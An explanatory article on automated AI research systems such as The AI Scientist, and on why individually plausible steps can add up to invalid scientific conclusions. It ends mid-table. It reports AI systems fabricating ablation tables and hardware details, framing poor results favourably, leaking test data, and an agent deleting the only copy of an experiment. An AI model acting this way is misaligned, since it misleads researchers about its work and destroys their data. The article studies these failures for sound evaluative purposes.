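# Automated AI research pipelines: plausible steps and invalid conclusions

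## What an automated research pipeline does and what makes a conclusion valid

An automated research pipeline is a series of software stages, built on language models, that takes a research project from a question to a written paper with little or no human help. Systems that run one are called AI scientist systems. They propose an idea, search the literature, write and run code, analyse the output and draft a paper, and many also review it. They are usually tested on machine learning research, because its experiments run entirely on a computer. People who have examined the resulting papers closely have often found flawed experiments, misstated results or claims that the data do not support, even where each stage looked reasonable.

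One small example is "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", a paper written by The AI Scientist, one of the best-known of these systems. The paper is about diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise. It proposed splitting the denoising network into two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for local detail, with a learned weight to balance them. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) checked their own system's work. They found that the idea was well motivated, the code matched its description, and the main numbers agreed exactly with the experimental logs. On a dinosaur-shaped dataset, the error measure fell from 0.989 to 0.862, a drop of 12.8%.

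The gain was in the logs, but the experiments did not establish the stated reason for it. A layer that should have enlarged the input to the "local" branch in effect left its size unchanged, so nothing obvious in the design made one branch global and the other local. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the network may work as a mixture of experts, an architecture that divides a task among sub-networks, but they say this too needs more rigorous study.

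### The stages of the AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford. Version 1 came out in August 2024 with the preprint *The AI Scientist*, and version 2 followed in April 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, describes both versions of the system.

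Version 1 starts from a template, a short human-written program that already runs a simple experiment. One template trains a small language model on Shakespeare. Another, used for the denoising paper, trains a diffusion model on four sets of two-dimensional points. A language model proposes variations on the template, each with a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.

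For an idea that survives, the system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, edits the template. If the program crashes, Aider receives the error message and can try up to four times to fix the code. A program that finishes but computes the wrong thing does not trigger a repair. After each run, the model writes notes in a journal, which inform the next experiment. Aider then fills in a blank conference paper section by section from the journal and the plots, taking citations from up to 20 rounds of literature search. A separate component, the Automated Reviewer, scores the finished paper. The whole process cost about $10 to $15 a paper.

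Version 2 needs no template. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) noticed that version 1 experimented short-sightedly, with each edit building on the one before, so in *The AI Scientist-v2* they replaced this linear process with a branching search. The system first writes a proposal that resembles an abstract, then writes its own starting code. It then goes through four experimental stages: building a working prototype, tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to find out what it contributes.

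Each stage builds a tree in which every node is one attempt at an experiment. A language model writes a plan and a program, and the system runs the program for at most an hour. If the program crashes, the system marks the node "buggy". If it finishes, a model that can read images checks the plots, and the node is also marked buggy if a label is unclear or a chart is misleading. The system then extends several nodes in parallel, trying to debug some of the buggy ones and improve the most promising of the rest. A language model chooses the promising nodes based on the performance figures, the course of training and the quality of the plots. When the stage ends, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there. For the workshop papers generated with version 2, Sakana's team set a budget of 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the other three.

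The published descriptions differ on when the tuning stage ends. According to Lu and colleagues, it ends when training curves are stable and runs have succeeded on at least two datasets. Yamada and colleagues write in their supplementary material that the program must outperform the baseline on metrics that the language model defined just after the idea stage. The second rule is more worrying because the pipeline can move on only after a favourable result.

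After the experiments, a language model summarizes the key results from the journal. Another model uses this summary to draft the whole paper, then revises it in response to comments on figures and formatting. The Automated Reviewer then reads the paper. A complete run takes from several hours to just over 15 hours.

### General coding agents

Both versions were built specifically for research. Their programmers fixed the order of the stages, and language models do the work inside each one. A general coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, has no fixed sequence of research stages. It is a model in a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and memory and runs it in a loop. At each turn, the model chooses whether to read a paper, write a program or rerun a test. It can therefore change course far more freely when an experiment goes wrong, but it runs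 a control experiment only if it chooses to or somebody asks for one.

Researchers still develop purpose-built systems. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, September 2026) presents a team of specialised agents that establishes baselines, runs ablations and answers a simulated peer review. Sakana's third system, released in October 2026, combines the two approaches by running general coding agents inside an outer pipeline. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) says that the earlier versions checked only loosely whether the code carried out the idea, which could lead to weak validation and to overfitting, where a method works on the data at hand but on little else.

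In the new design, one agent must state a falsifiable hypothesis and a plan without running anything, and another agent tests the hypothesis. The system scores candidates during the search with one program and can evaluate the winner with a second. When the system writes these programs, a judge model checks that they use separate data. An auditing agent compares the draft paper with the stored results and flags overstated claims. Lange and colleagues also ran 70 research campaigns on five tasks with four harnesses. The choice of model affected the papers' scores more than the choice of harness did. The Automated Reviewer assigned those scores, and Lange and colleagues do not treat them as evidence that the science is correct.

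### The parts of a machine-learning experiment

A machine-learning model contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program adjusts them step by step to reduce the model's errors on the *training data*. Researchers choose between designs and settings by comparing results on separate *validation data*. They set aside a third portion, the *held-out test set*, and use it once, at the end, to measure final performance. The measurement is trustworthy only if the test data influenced neither the training nor the researchers' choices.

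A paper from version 2 shows how easily that condition fails. It tested whether a certain penalty during training helps a network generalise to new arithmetic expressions, and it later scored above the acceptance threshold in a trial peer review at a workshop. The system's program drew the training and test expressions at random from the same generator, which is ordinary practice, but it never checked for duplicates. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set, so a network could have answered the overlapping questions from memory.

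The *baseline* is the existing method against which researchers compare a new one. The 12.8% drop in the denoising paper is relative to the template's original network. For a fair comparison, both methods need the same data and the same amount of computing and tuning.

Training also involves chance. A random number generator usually sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and a *random seed* determines the numbers it generates. The same program with another seed gives a slightly different score, so careful researchers use several seeds and report the average and spread of the scores. By convention, a difference between two methods has *statistical significance* if a gap at least as large would arise less than 5% of the time when the methods were equally good.

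Suppose a new method averages 82.0% accuracy over five seeds and the baseline averages 81.2%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The standard error of the difference is √(1²/5 + 1²/5), or about 0.63 points. The gap of 0.8 points is about 1.3 standard errors, but with so few runs it would have to be about 2.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. These results therefore give little reason to prefer the new method.

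At the end of each stage, after the search has chosen the best node, Version 2 repeats that node's experiment with different seeds. During the search, the developers prompt a language model to name the biggest problem with an experiment, and they added the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor because we'll take care of that later."

The *run log* records what a system did, including its commands, code versions, outputs and abandoned attempts. An outsider can use it to check that a number in a table came from the experiment named beside it. Version 2's log contains the code, plan, results, error messages and judge's comments for every node. Developers release such records less often than code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds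 or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Plausible steps and valid conclusions

A *plausible step* is one that a competent reader would accept when seeing it alone, such as drawing test questions from a random generator. A *valid conclusion* is one that the research actually done supports, at the strength and generality with which it is stated. A conclusion can be true without being valid, because a careless experiment can arrive at a true claim by luck. The two branches of the denoising network may really divide the work as the system wrote, but a reader has no good reason yet to believe it.

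Methodologists, chiefly in psychology and the social sciences, distinguish four kinds of validity, and each can fail separately.

A conclusion lacks *statistical validity* when chance could account for the result. Lange and colleagues report a case in which a draft stated that a new training method "significantly exceeds" a rival. The human researchers, who were using a development version of The Agentic Scientist, changed the claim to "on par" after adding proper statistical analyses.

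An experiment lacks *internal validity* if the difference it finds is real but something other than the proposed cause produced it. For example, a new network may beat the baseline simply because it has more parameters. The AI Scientist is prone to this error because, according to its developers, it has difficulty keeping the number of parameters, the amount of computation and the running time equal when comparing methods. The denoising paper's failure is also one of internal validity.

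A measure has *construct validity* if it captures what it is meant to capture. Perplexity, for example, is meant to capture how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, and lower values are better. In some version 1 runs, the program leaked information from later in the text to the model, which lowered perplexity without improving prediction. The duplicated arithmetic questions caused a similar problem, because accuracy on them could reflect memory as much as generalisation.

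A result that survives all these objections may still lack *external validity*, meaning that it does not hold in other settings. The arithmetic paper had "Neural Network Generalization" in its title, but its main tests of the penalty used short synthetic expressions and one type of network, the LSTM, an older design for processing sequences. Its experiments could not show whether the finding extends to transformers, the design behind current language models.

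### Failures that the developers report

In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues list several faults in their system, the AI Scientist: naive or underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, a lack of deep methodological rigour, errors in carrying out experiments, figures duplicated between the main text and the appendix, and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations. They don't list how often each fault occurs. Some are also much harder to catch than others. A reader can easily spot a duplicated figure but may be able to find an incorrect implementation only by checking the code.

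According to the supplementary material, separate runs often produce very similar ideas, and many ideas never become papers. Across three templates, version 1 running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 154 ideas into 81 complete papers. Even successful implementations can contain subtle errors that are hard to find without manual inspection. The system sometimes misjudges which of two numbers is larger, and it tends to describe bad results favorably. In the denoising paper, it called a change from 0.090 to 0.093 a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better on that measure. Early versions invented whole tables of ablation results when they lacked the data. Explicit instructions reduced that problem, but the system still made up details such as the hardware it had used.

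Lu and colleagues expect that better models may soon remove many of the implementation and debugging problems. They are less sure about overconfident errors, which have persisted and could keep people from relying on such systems' output. Yamada and colleagues advise against taking the scientific content of papers from the version they studied at face value. They recommend that practitioners treat the papers as hints of ideas worth following up.

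## Why plausible steps do not add up to a valid conclusion

A reader who goes through an automated project stage by stage and finds nothing wrong will usually trust its conclusion. That trust rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Every step of the project passed a check.
2. A step that passes a check is sound.
3. A project whose steps are all sound reaches a valid conclusion.

The check might be a test program, a judge model (a language model that grades another system's work) or a person reading the code. Sound steps are necessary for a good project, but the argument works only if they are also sufficient. A chess player, for example, can make only legal moves and still lose. The last premise is tempting because good projects generally do consist of sound steps.

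The argument can fail in several separate ways, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

### Small risks accumulate

A check rarely makes a step certain. Suppose each checked step is 98% likely to be right and a conclusion needs 50 of them. If the errors are independent, so that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error elsewhere, all 50 steps are right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. A reader could have good reason to approve every step and still expect the project to contain a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that at 99% per step, the probability falls below one half at 69 steps.

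Philosophers call a version of this problem the preface paradox. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagined an author who believes every statement in his new book. Because readers found errors in his earlier books, he also believes that this one contains at least one false statement, and he says so in the preface. Both attitudes look reasonable, but his beliefs cannot all be true.

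Makinson tentatively separated the rationality of a belief from the rationality of a set of beliefs. The example shows only that each of the author's beliefs is rational, including the one in the preface. Makinson accepted the awkward consequence that the set is not rational, and that an author who wants a rational set has to change some of the beliefs. Similarly, a reader of an automated paper can have good reasons to accept each of 50 steps without having a good reason to accept that all 50 are right.

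He returned to the subject in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), where he said that joining separately accepted conclusions into one is unreliable in uncertain inference. He partly rehabilitated the practice as a "lossy" rule. Probability theory limits the loss, because the risk that a combined claim is false is never greater than the sum of the risks of its parts. Two steps with a 2% risk each have a joint risk of at most 4%. For 50 such steps the limit is 100%, so it no longer constrains the risk.

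A good objection to this calculation is that it assumes every error matters and none is ever corrected. Real errors cluster, some are harmless, and people or programs catch others later.

The probability that every step is right can depend heavily on how errors cluster. With 50 steps that are each 98% likely to be right, it could be as high as 98%, if the errors always occurred together, or as low as zero, if exactly one step went wrong in every project. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how far errors cluster in 2,518 runs by AI agents on software engineering, computer terminal and bioinformatics tasks. Runs on the terminal tasks averaged 33 steps, and the longest runs in the collection reached 200. A step counted as wrong if it was a mistake given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any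 solution. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For the terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

If the software rates held throughout a run of 50 steps, about 21% of runs would contain no mistakes. If mistakes were independent but just as frequent overall, only about 9% of runs would contain none. Clustering therefore makes a run without mistakes more likely, but once a run goes wrong, it tends to stay wrong.

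Repairing errors can matter even more. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that uses invented numbers. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without any repair, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, with the error rate unchanged, about six in ten survive, and nearly all of those end without errors.

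The objection therefore holds where something reveals errors and the system responds. This is often true of software tasks. According to Rahman and colleagues, software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message revealed what they had missed. On the terminal tasks, where feedback was poorer, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. On the scientific tasks, they tended to miss their mistakes and leave them unrepaired. Rahman and colleagues call these differences between fields directional because they are based on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

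Agents can fail to act on evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covered only failed runs, so these figures don't measure how often agents recover in general. In an experiment they cite that used deliberately faulty tools, agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong number that looked believable.

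Many research errors don't cause a crash. If a test set overlaps with the training data, the code still produces an accuracy figure that looks normal. The first version of The AI Scientist attempted repairs only after a crash, so it had no way to respond to such a figure. Later correction therefore protects an automated project's code better than its scientific reasoning.

### Support does not pass down a chain

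A series of research steps can fail to support its conclusion even if no step contains an error, because research seldom proceeds by strict deduction. More often, the data support an intermediate claim, which supports the conclusion. Both inferences can be good even when the data count against the conclusion.

For example, suppose we roll a fair 12-sided die. Let A be the claim that the roll is 1, 2, 3 or 4, B that it is 3, 4, 5 or 6, and C that it is 5, 6 or 7. Learning A raises the probability of B from 1/3 to 1/2, and learning B raises the probability of C from 1/4 to 1/2. But if A is true, C is impossible. B supports C only because both include 5 and 6, and A rules those out, leaving 3 and 4 as the only rolls that fit both A and B.

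In philosophy, one claim *supports* another if learning the first would raise the probability of the second. Philosophers have known since at least the early 1970s that this relation is not transitive, meaning that A can support B and B can support C without A supporting C. *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (Roche, 2012) gives the example of a card drawn from an ordinary pack. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red, and learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond, but a heart cannot be a diamond.

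Much of the later work asks when support does carry over. Tomoji Shogenji proved in 2003 that it does if B "screens off" A from C. This means that once we know whether B is true, A tells us nothing more about C. In that case the total effect of A on C is a simple product:

P(C | A) − P(C) = [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)] × [P(B | A) − P(B)]

Both factors on the right are positive whenever A supports B and B supports C, so A must support C when the condition holds. If the die had satisfied the condition, A would have raised the probability of C by 3/8 × 1/6, or 1/16. A actually lowers that probability by 1/4, because it has a strong effect on the probability of C that does not go through B.

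The same formula shows that support weakens even where it carries over. In the hypothetical case, A raises the probability of B by 1/6 but that of C by only 1/16. Roche and Shogenji prove this in *Dwindling Confirmation* for chains that meet the screening-off condition and for a wide class of measures of support. After a long chain of honest inferences, the data can therefore give very little support to the claim at the end.

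Screening off is a stricter condition than necessary. Roche proves that support also carries over if A never counts against C once we know whether B is true. Suppose a reliable witness reports that a neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. The report is evidence that the car is a Ferrari, and a Ferrari is a sports car. Even if the witness got the make wrong, the report is still some evidence that the car is a sports car, so the support carries over.

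The arithmetic paper from version 2 of The AI Scientist shows how two plausible steps can fail to support a conclusion. Many test questions also appeared in the training data, which makes a high test score more likely. A high score ordinarily makes it more likely that the network generalises. But the duplicated questions are no evidence of generalisation, and anyone who has seen the high score should become *less* confident of generalisation after learning about them. If a pipeline passes only the score to the stage that writes the paper, that stage lacks the fact that undermines the inference.

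A chain of claims can fail even when each claim makes the next one highly probable. In a lottery with 100 tickets, let A be the claim that ticket 1 wins, B that the winner is one of tickets 1 to 50, and C that it is one of tickets 2 to 50. If A is true, B is certain, and if B is true, C is 98% probable, but A rules out C. Roche examines several stricter notions of support in *Evidential Support, Transitivity, and Screening-Off* (2015), including one that also requires the supported claim to be highly probable.

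A chain of support can fail even when its second link is strictly logical. Roche adapts an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which an animal looks like a zebra. Its appearance supports the claim that it is a zebra, and if it is a zebra, it cannot be a cleverly disguised mule. But its appearance hardly supports the claim that it is not a disguised mule, since a disguised mule would look the same.

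Suppose a research team starts with a 30% probability that its new language model genuinely predicts text better, a 10% probability that its program leaks later text to the model, and a 60% probability that neither is true. Perplexity would be low in 90% of the genuine cases, all of the leaks and 10% of the rest. When the team sees low perplexity, the probability of a genuine improvement rises from 30% to 63%, and the probability of a leak rises from 10% to 23%. The team now has more reason to believe in the improvement and more reason to look for a leak, even though a genuine improvement would rule out a leak. It would be a mistake to argue that the score is low, so the model is better, so there is no leak, because the low score makes a leak more likely.

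### Faults that no single step contains

Some faults exist only in the relation between steps, so even a perfect check of each step on its own would miss them. The clearest example is reporting the best of many runs. If a method averages 81.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between random seeds, someone who runs it ten times and reports the highest score will report about 82.7% on average. Each of the ten programs is correct, and one of them did produce the reported score, but the extra 1.5 points come entirely from choosing the highest result.

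The same thing happens with significance tests. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of passing one, the chance that at least one method passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Selection can occur even when a researcher performs only one analysis, a problem statisticians call forking paths.

Choosing the best run is often sensible, so an inspector who checks each step separately may not object to it. An engineer who must install one of ten trained networks should install the one with the highest validation score. The mistake is to use that same score as the estimate of how good the chosen network is. To detect this, the inspector has to know where the number came from and how many others there were, which means looking at the whole set of runs. Measuring the chosen network again on fresh data removes the problem without changing the choice.

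Reusing data can create the same problem. Tuning a method's settings on a dataset is normal, and so is measuring accuracy on one. But if one program tunes the settings and another measures accuracy on the same data, the measurement no longer shows how the method will perform on new data. Whether a test set is held out depends on how the rest of the project used it.

Rahman and colleagues describe a similar case from records of agents at work. An agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and deleting it destroyed weeks of computation. Each step looked reasonable, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. In about 43% of failed runs, the researchers found no single decisive mistake, and the failure built up gradually. Human annotators had labelled the last step correct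 in 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, so checking only that step would not have revealed the failure.

### Checks that bad work also passes

Passing a check is stronger evidence that a conclusion is valid when invalid conclusions rarely pass. Suppose 30% of a pipeline's conclusions are valid, and a check passes 95% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones. Of every 1,000 conclusions, 285 valid ones and 420 invalid ones pass. A conclusion that passes therefore has a 285/705, or about 40%, chance of being valid, up from 30% before the check.

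A verifier can have high overall accuracy and still accept much of the flawed work it checks. If most of the work is sound, a verifier that approves everything will usually be right. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a verifier accepts flawed work.

Repeating a weak check helps a great deal if the repetitions are independent. When a check passes 95% of valid work and 60% of invalid work, each pass multiplies the odds of validity by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. Five independent passes multiply the odds by about 10, which raises the probability of validity from 30% to 81%. A single check that passed only 5% of invalid work would raise it to 89%.

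If all five checks share the same blind spot, whatever gets past one gets past them all. The other four then add nothing, and the probability of catching an invalid conclusion stays at 40%. Wang and colleagues state the general rule for two checks, which is that the probability of both missing a fault equals the first check's miss rate times the second's miss rate *on the faults that the first one missed*. With the figures above, two independent checks would let through 36% of invalid conclusions, while two with the same blind spot would let through 60%.

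Even a partial blind spot limits what additional checks can achieve. Suppose half of the invalid conclusions contain a fault that no available check can detect, and each check passes 20% of the others. One check still passes 60% of invalid conclusions, as before. But the undetectable half gets through however many checks the team adds, so the probability that a fully approved conclusion is valid cannot exceed 0.30/0.65, or 46%.

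Judge models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a set of sentence pairs and asked whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards the other. The majority verdict of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer for each pair. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

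Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel got 72.0% of answers correct, about the same as its best member's 71.8%.

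Stronger models make fewer errors, but they seem to share more of the ones that remain. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. Their main panel used five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. These ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors, since three models from Google shared about as many.

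Neither study tested judges on research papers, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their data, adding the five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three leading models alone gave a more accurate majority vote on that set (93.3% against 91.5%). The measurements do show that the judges' votes are not independent, so their separate reliabilities cannot simply be multiplied together.

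A check adds most when it uses evidence that earlier checks did not. Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule at the same level of safety. In research, five readers of one manuscript all depend on what it includes, while a person who reruns the code or tests the claim on new data has another source of evidence.

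Automated pipelines seldom contain such a source. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found nine systems that run the whole research loop without a person. Seven mechanically reran their own experiments, and the developers of an eighth claimed validation without any outside check. Only the ninth tested its results against an external measurement inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

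### Why formal proof is different

In a formal proof, checking every step is enough to show that the conclusion is valid. The proof is written precisely enough for a computer to test each line against fixed rules of logic, and applying these rules to true statements always produces another true statement. So if the axioms are true and every line obeys the rules, the theorem must be true.

A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose can look rigorous and still be invalid. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a test on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already classified as valid or invalid. A language model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed presented false mathematical facts, unfamiliar to the model, in a form that looked rigorous. Ten invalid proofs are too few to give a reliable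 detection rate, but the misses suggest that the model judges proofs partly by appearance.

Formal checking can make even a very long proof reliable. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. If each line had carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of error, the probability that the whole proof was correct would have been about 4 in 100 million. But nobody had to rely on those odds, because a small program called the kernel checks every inference. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

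Proof also avoids the other difficulties. If each step follows logically from the previous ones, the conclusion follows from the premises, whereas probabilistic support may not carry through a chain of steps. Selection does no harm either, because a proof found after a million failed attempts is as good as one found on the first try, whereas a significance test that succeeds after many failures is much weaker evidence. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, makes a related point about work on knots, in which neural networks found patterns and mathematicians then proved the theorems that the patterns suggested. Nobody could explain the networks' reasoning, but this did not matter because the proofs did not depend on it. Mo argues that fields without proof need another means of justification, and proposes automatically recording everything an agent does.

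Some risk of a shared blind spot remains in the checker itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and that people found a short burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Lean's users recommend running a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland listed the tests he ran on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written kernels accepted the full proof.

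The guarantee covers only the theorem as stated in Lean, which could differ from the one mathematicians care about. Two of the four criteria that the Lean and Mathlib communities applied address this risk. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

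*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the *claim* an author states in a paper, the *artefact* the computer runs, and the *verdict* the computer reports. A reliable tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but no tool ensures that the artefact faithfully represents the claim. The gap between claim and artefact can widen when an AI system translates an informal argument into Lean and is judged only on whether Lean accepts the result. The system keeps revising until the code compiles, and it may end up replacing the author's argument instead of translating it.

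Experts could close the gap for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement is short and mathematicians have studied it for more than 150 years. An empirical claim has no such fixed form. A statistics program can correctly calculate that p is below 0.05, but no one can tell from its input data how many other analyses the researcher would have accepted, or whether the experiment bears on the question in the paper's title.

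## The garden of forking paths in human research

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It therefore depends on the results that other data would have given. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, pointed out that those results depend on how the researcher would have analyzed the other data. If different data would have led to a different test, the usual p-value is wrong, even if the researcher ran only one test and chose it in good faith.

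Gelman and Loken took the title "The Garden of Forking Paths" from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Their paper built on *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which used the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the many decisions a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which control variables to include.

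### One test, many possible tests

Gelman and Loken write y for the data, T for the test, and φ (phi) for the choices that go into the test. They compare four procedures:

- A fixed test, T(y). Only one test is possible, and the researcher runs it.
- A prespecified test, T(y; φ). Many tests are possible, but the researcher settles the choices before seeing the data.
- A data-dependent test, T(y; φ(y)). The researcher runs one test, but its details depend on the data, so other data would have led to another test.
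- Fishing, T(y; φ_best(y)). The researcher runs several tests, with choices φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and reports the best result.

A 5% significance level gives a 5% false-positive rate for the fixed test and the prespecified test. Gelman and Loken think that several prominent psychology papers report data-dependent tests. Researchers often take this criticism as an accusation of fishing. They answer, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis, as if that meant they had chosen it in advance.

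Gelman and Loken say that a p-value describes data that nobody observed, so a paper that reports one can be criticised for analyses its researchers never ran. They admit that this is somewhat paradoxical, and it may seem unfair.

### Red and pink shirts

One of their examples is a 2013 paper by the psychologists Beall and Tracy. It reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink shirts than women at other points in the menstrual cycle. The data came from 100 online volunteers and 24 college students.

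Beall and Tracy counted red and pink together. If only pink had shown a difference, that would also have fitted their theory, which was about red and shades of red. They compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. Durante and colleagues, who published a similar study of women's votes in the same journal that year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and dropped the rest. If Beall and Tracy had seen a lot of red in the first days of the cycle, they could have done the same and said, correctly, that they were following the literature. Beall and Tracy also found the pattern in both of their samples. If it had appeared in only one, the age difference between the students and the other volunteers could have explained why.

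Three options for the colour (red, pink or both), two for the comparison days and three for the sample (students, internet volunteers or both) give 18 possible analyses. The rules for excluding people add more. Nine of the 24 students did not meet the study's own requirement to be more than five days from the start of a period, but Beall and Tracy kept them in the sample.

Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, drawn from earlier research that included a paper of their own. Gelman and Loken accept this but answer that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that the earlier research did not determine which to test. Each choice can look like the only sensible one once researchers have seen the data. When Beall and Tracy also objected to the forking-paths paper, Gelman (2014) linked to their comments on his blog and repeated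 that a single analysis can have a multiple-comparisons problem.

Gelman and Loken say that the evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than the p-value suggests, not that the hypothesis is false. They guess that a replication with a fixed plan would have about a 5% chance of reaching significance, the same as if there were no effect.

A researcher could also concede all of this and argue that a paper should report what the data showed, whatever the plan was. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to this reply, but it means giving up the p-value and weighing the result against what was already known. They illustrate this with a 2011 experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem, in which students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time (p = 0.01). If every success rate from 0 to 100% had been equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate is above 50%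 would be over 99%. But earlier attempts to demonstrate precognition had not produced a reliable effect, so that assumption is far too favorable to precognition.

### How much the error rate can rise

Suppose a drug has no effect and a researcher tests it on eight separate groups of patients, each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

Now suppose she only plots the averages. She notices that the gap between treated and untreated patients is largest among older women, thinks of a good biological reason for it, and runs a single test on that group. If the groups are equal in size and their measurements vary equally, the largest gap also has the smallest p-value. Her one test is therefore significant whenever any of the eight would have been, so its false-positive rate is also 34%.

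This is the worst case for eight independent paths. If a choice depends on the data but is unrelated to the result, such as discarding readings from a sensor that turns out to be broken, the false-positive rate stays at 5%. In most studies the data probably influence the choice only partly, so the rate lies somewhere in between.

The paths are also seldom independent. Two analyses of the same people share most of their data, so a fluke that makes one significant often makes the other significant too. The false positives are therefore concentrated in fewer datasets. For eight tests whose statistics follow a normal distribution, the chance of at least one false positive is 34% if the tests are independent, about 25% if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, about 12% at a correlation of 0.9, and 5% at a correlation of 1, where all eight are the same test.

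Forking paths do the most harm when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. Gelman and Loken say they would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurements, because most reasonable analyses would then find the effect.

### The song that made students younger

Simmons and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a real experiment. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than those who heard the instrumental (p = 0.040).

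Every sentence of this report was true, even though a song cannot change when somebody was born. The report left out that the experiment had 34 participants and a third song, and that the students had answered ten other questions. The researchers had also checked the results after about every ten participants, without deciding in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

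They then simulated four common kinds of flexibility. Each scenario used 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect, and most began with 20 people in each of two groups. The table shows how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level.

| Flexibility | False positives |
|---|---|
| Two related outcome measures, tested separately and as an average | 9.5% |
| Ten more people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
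| Taking gender into account or leaving it out | 11.7% |
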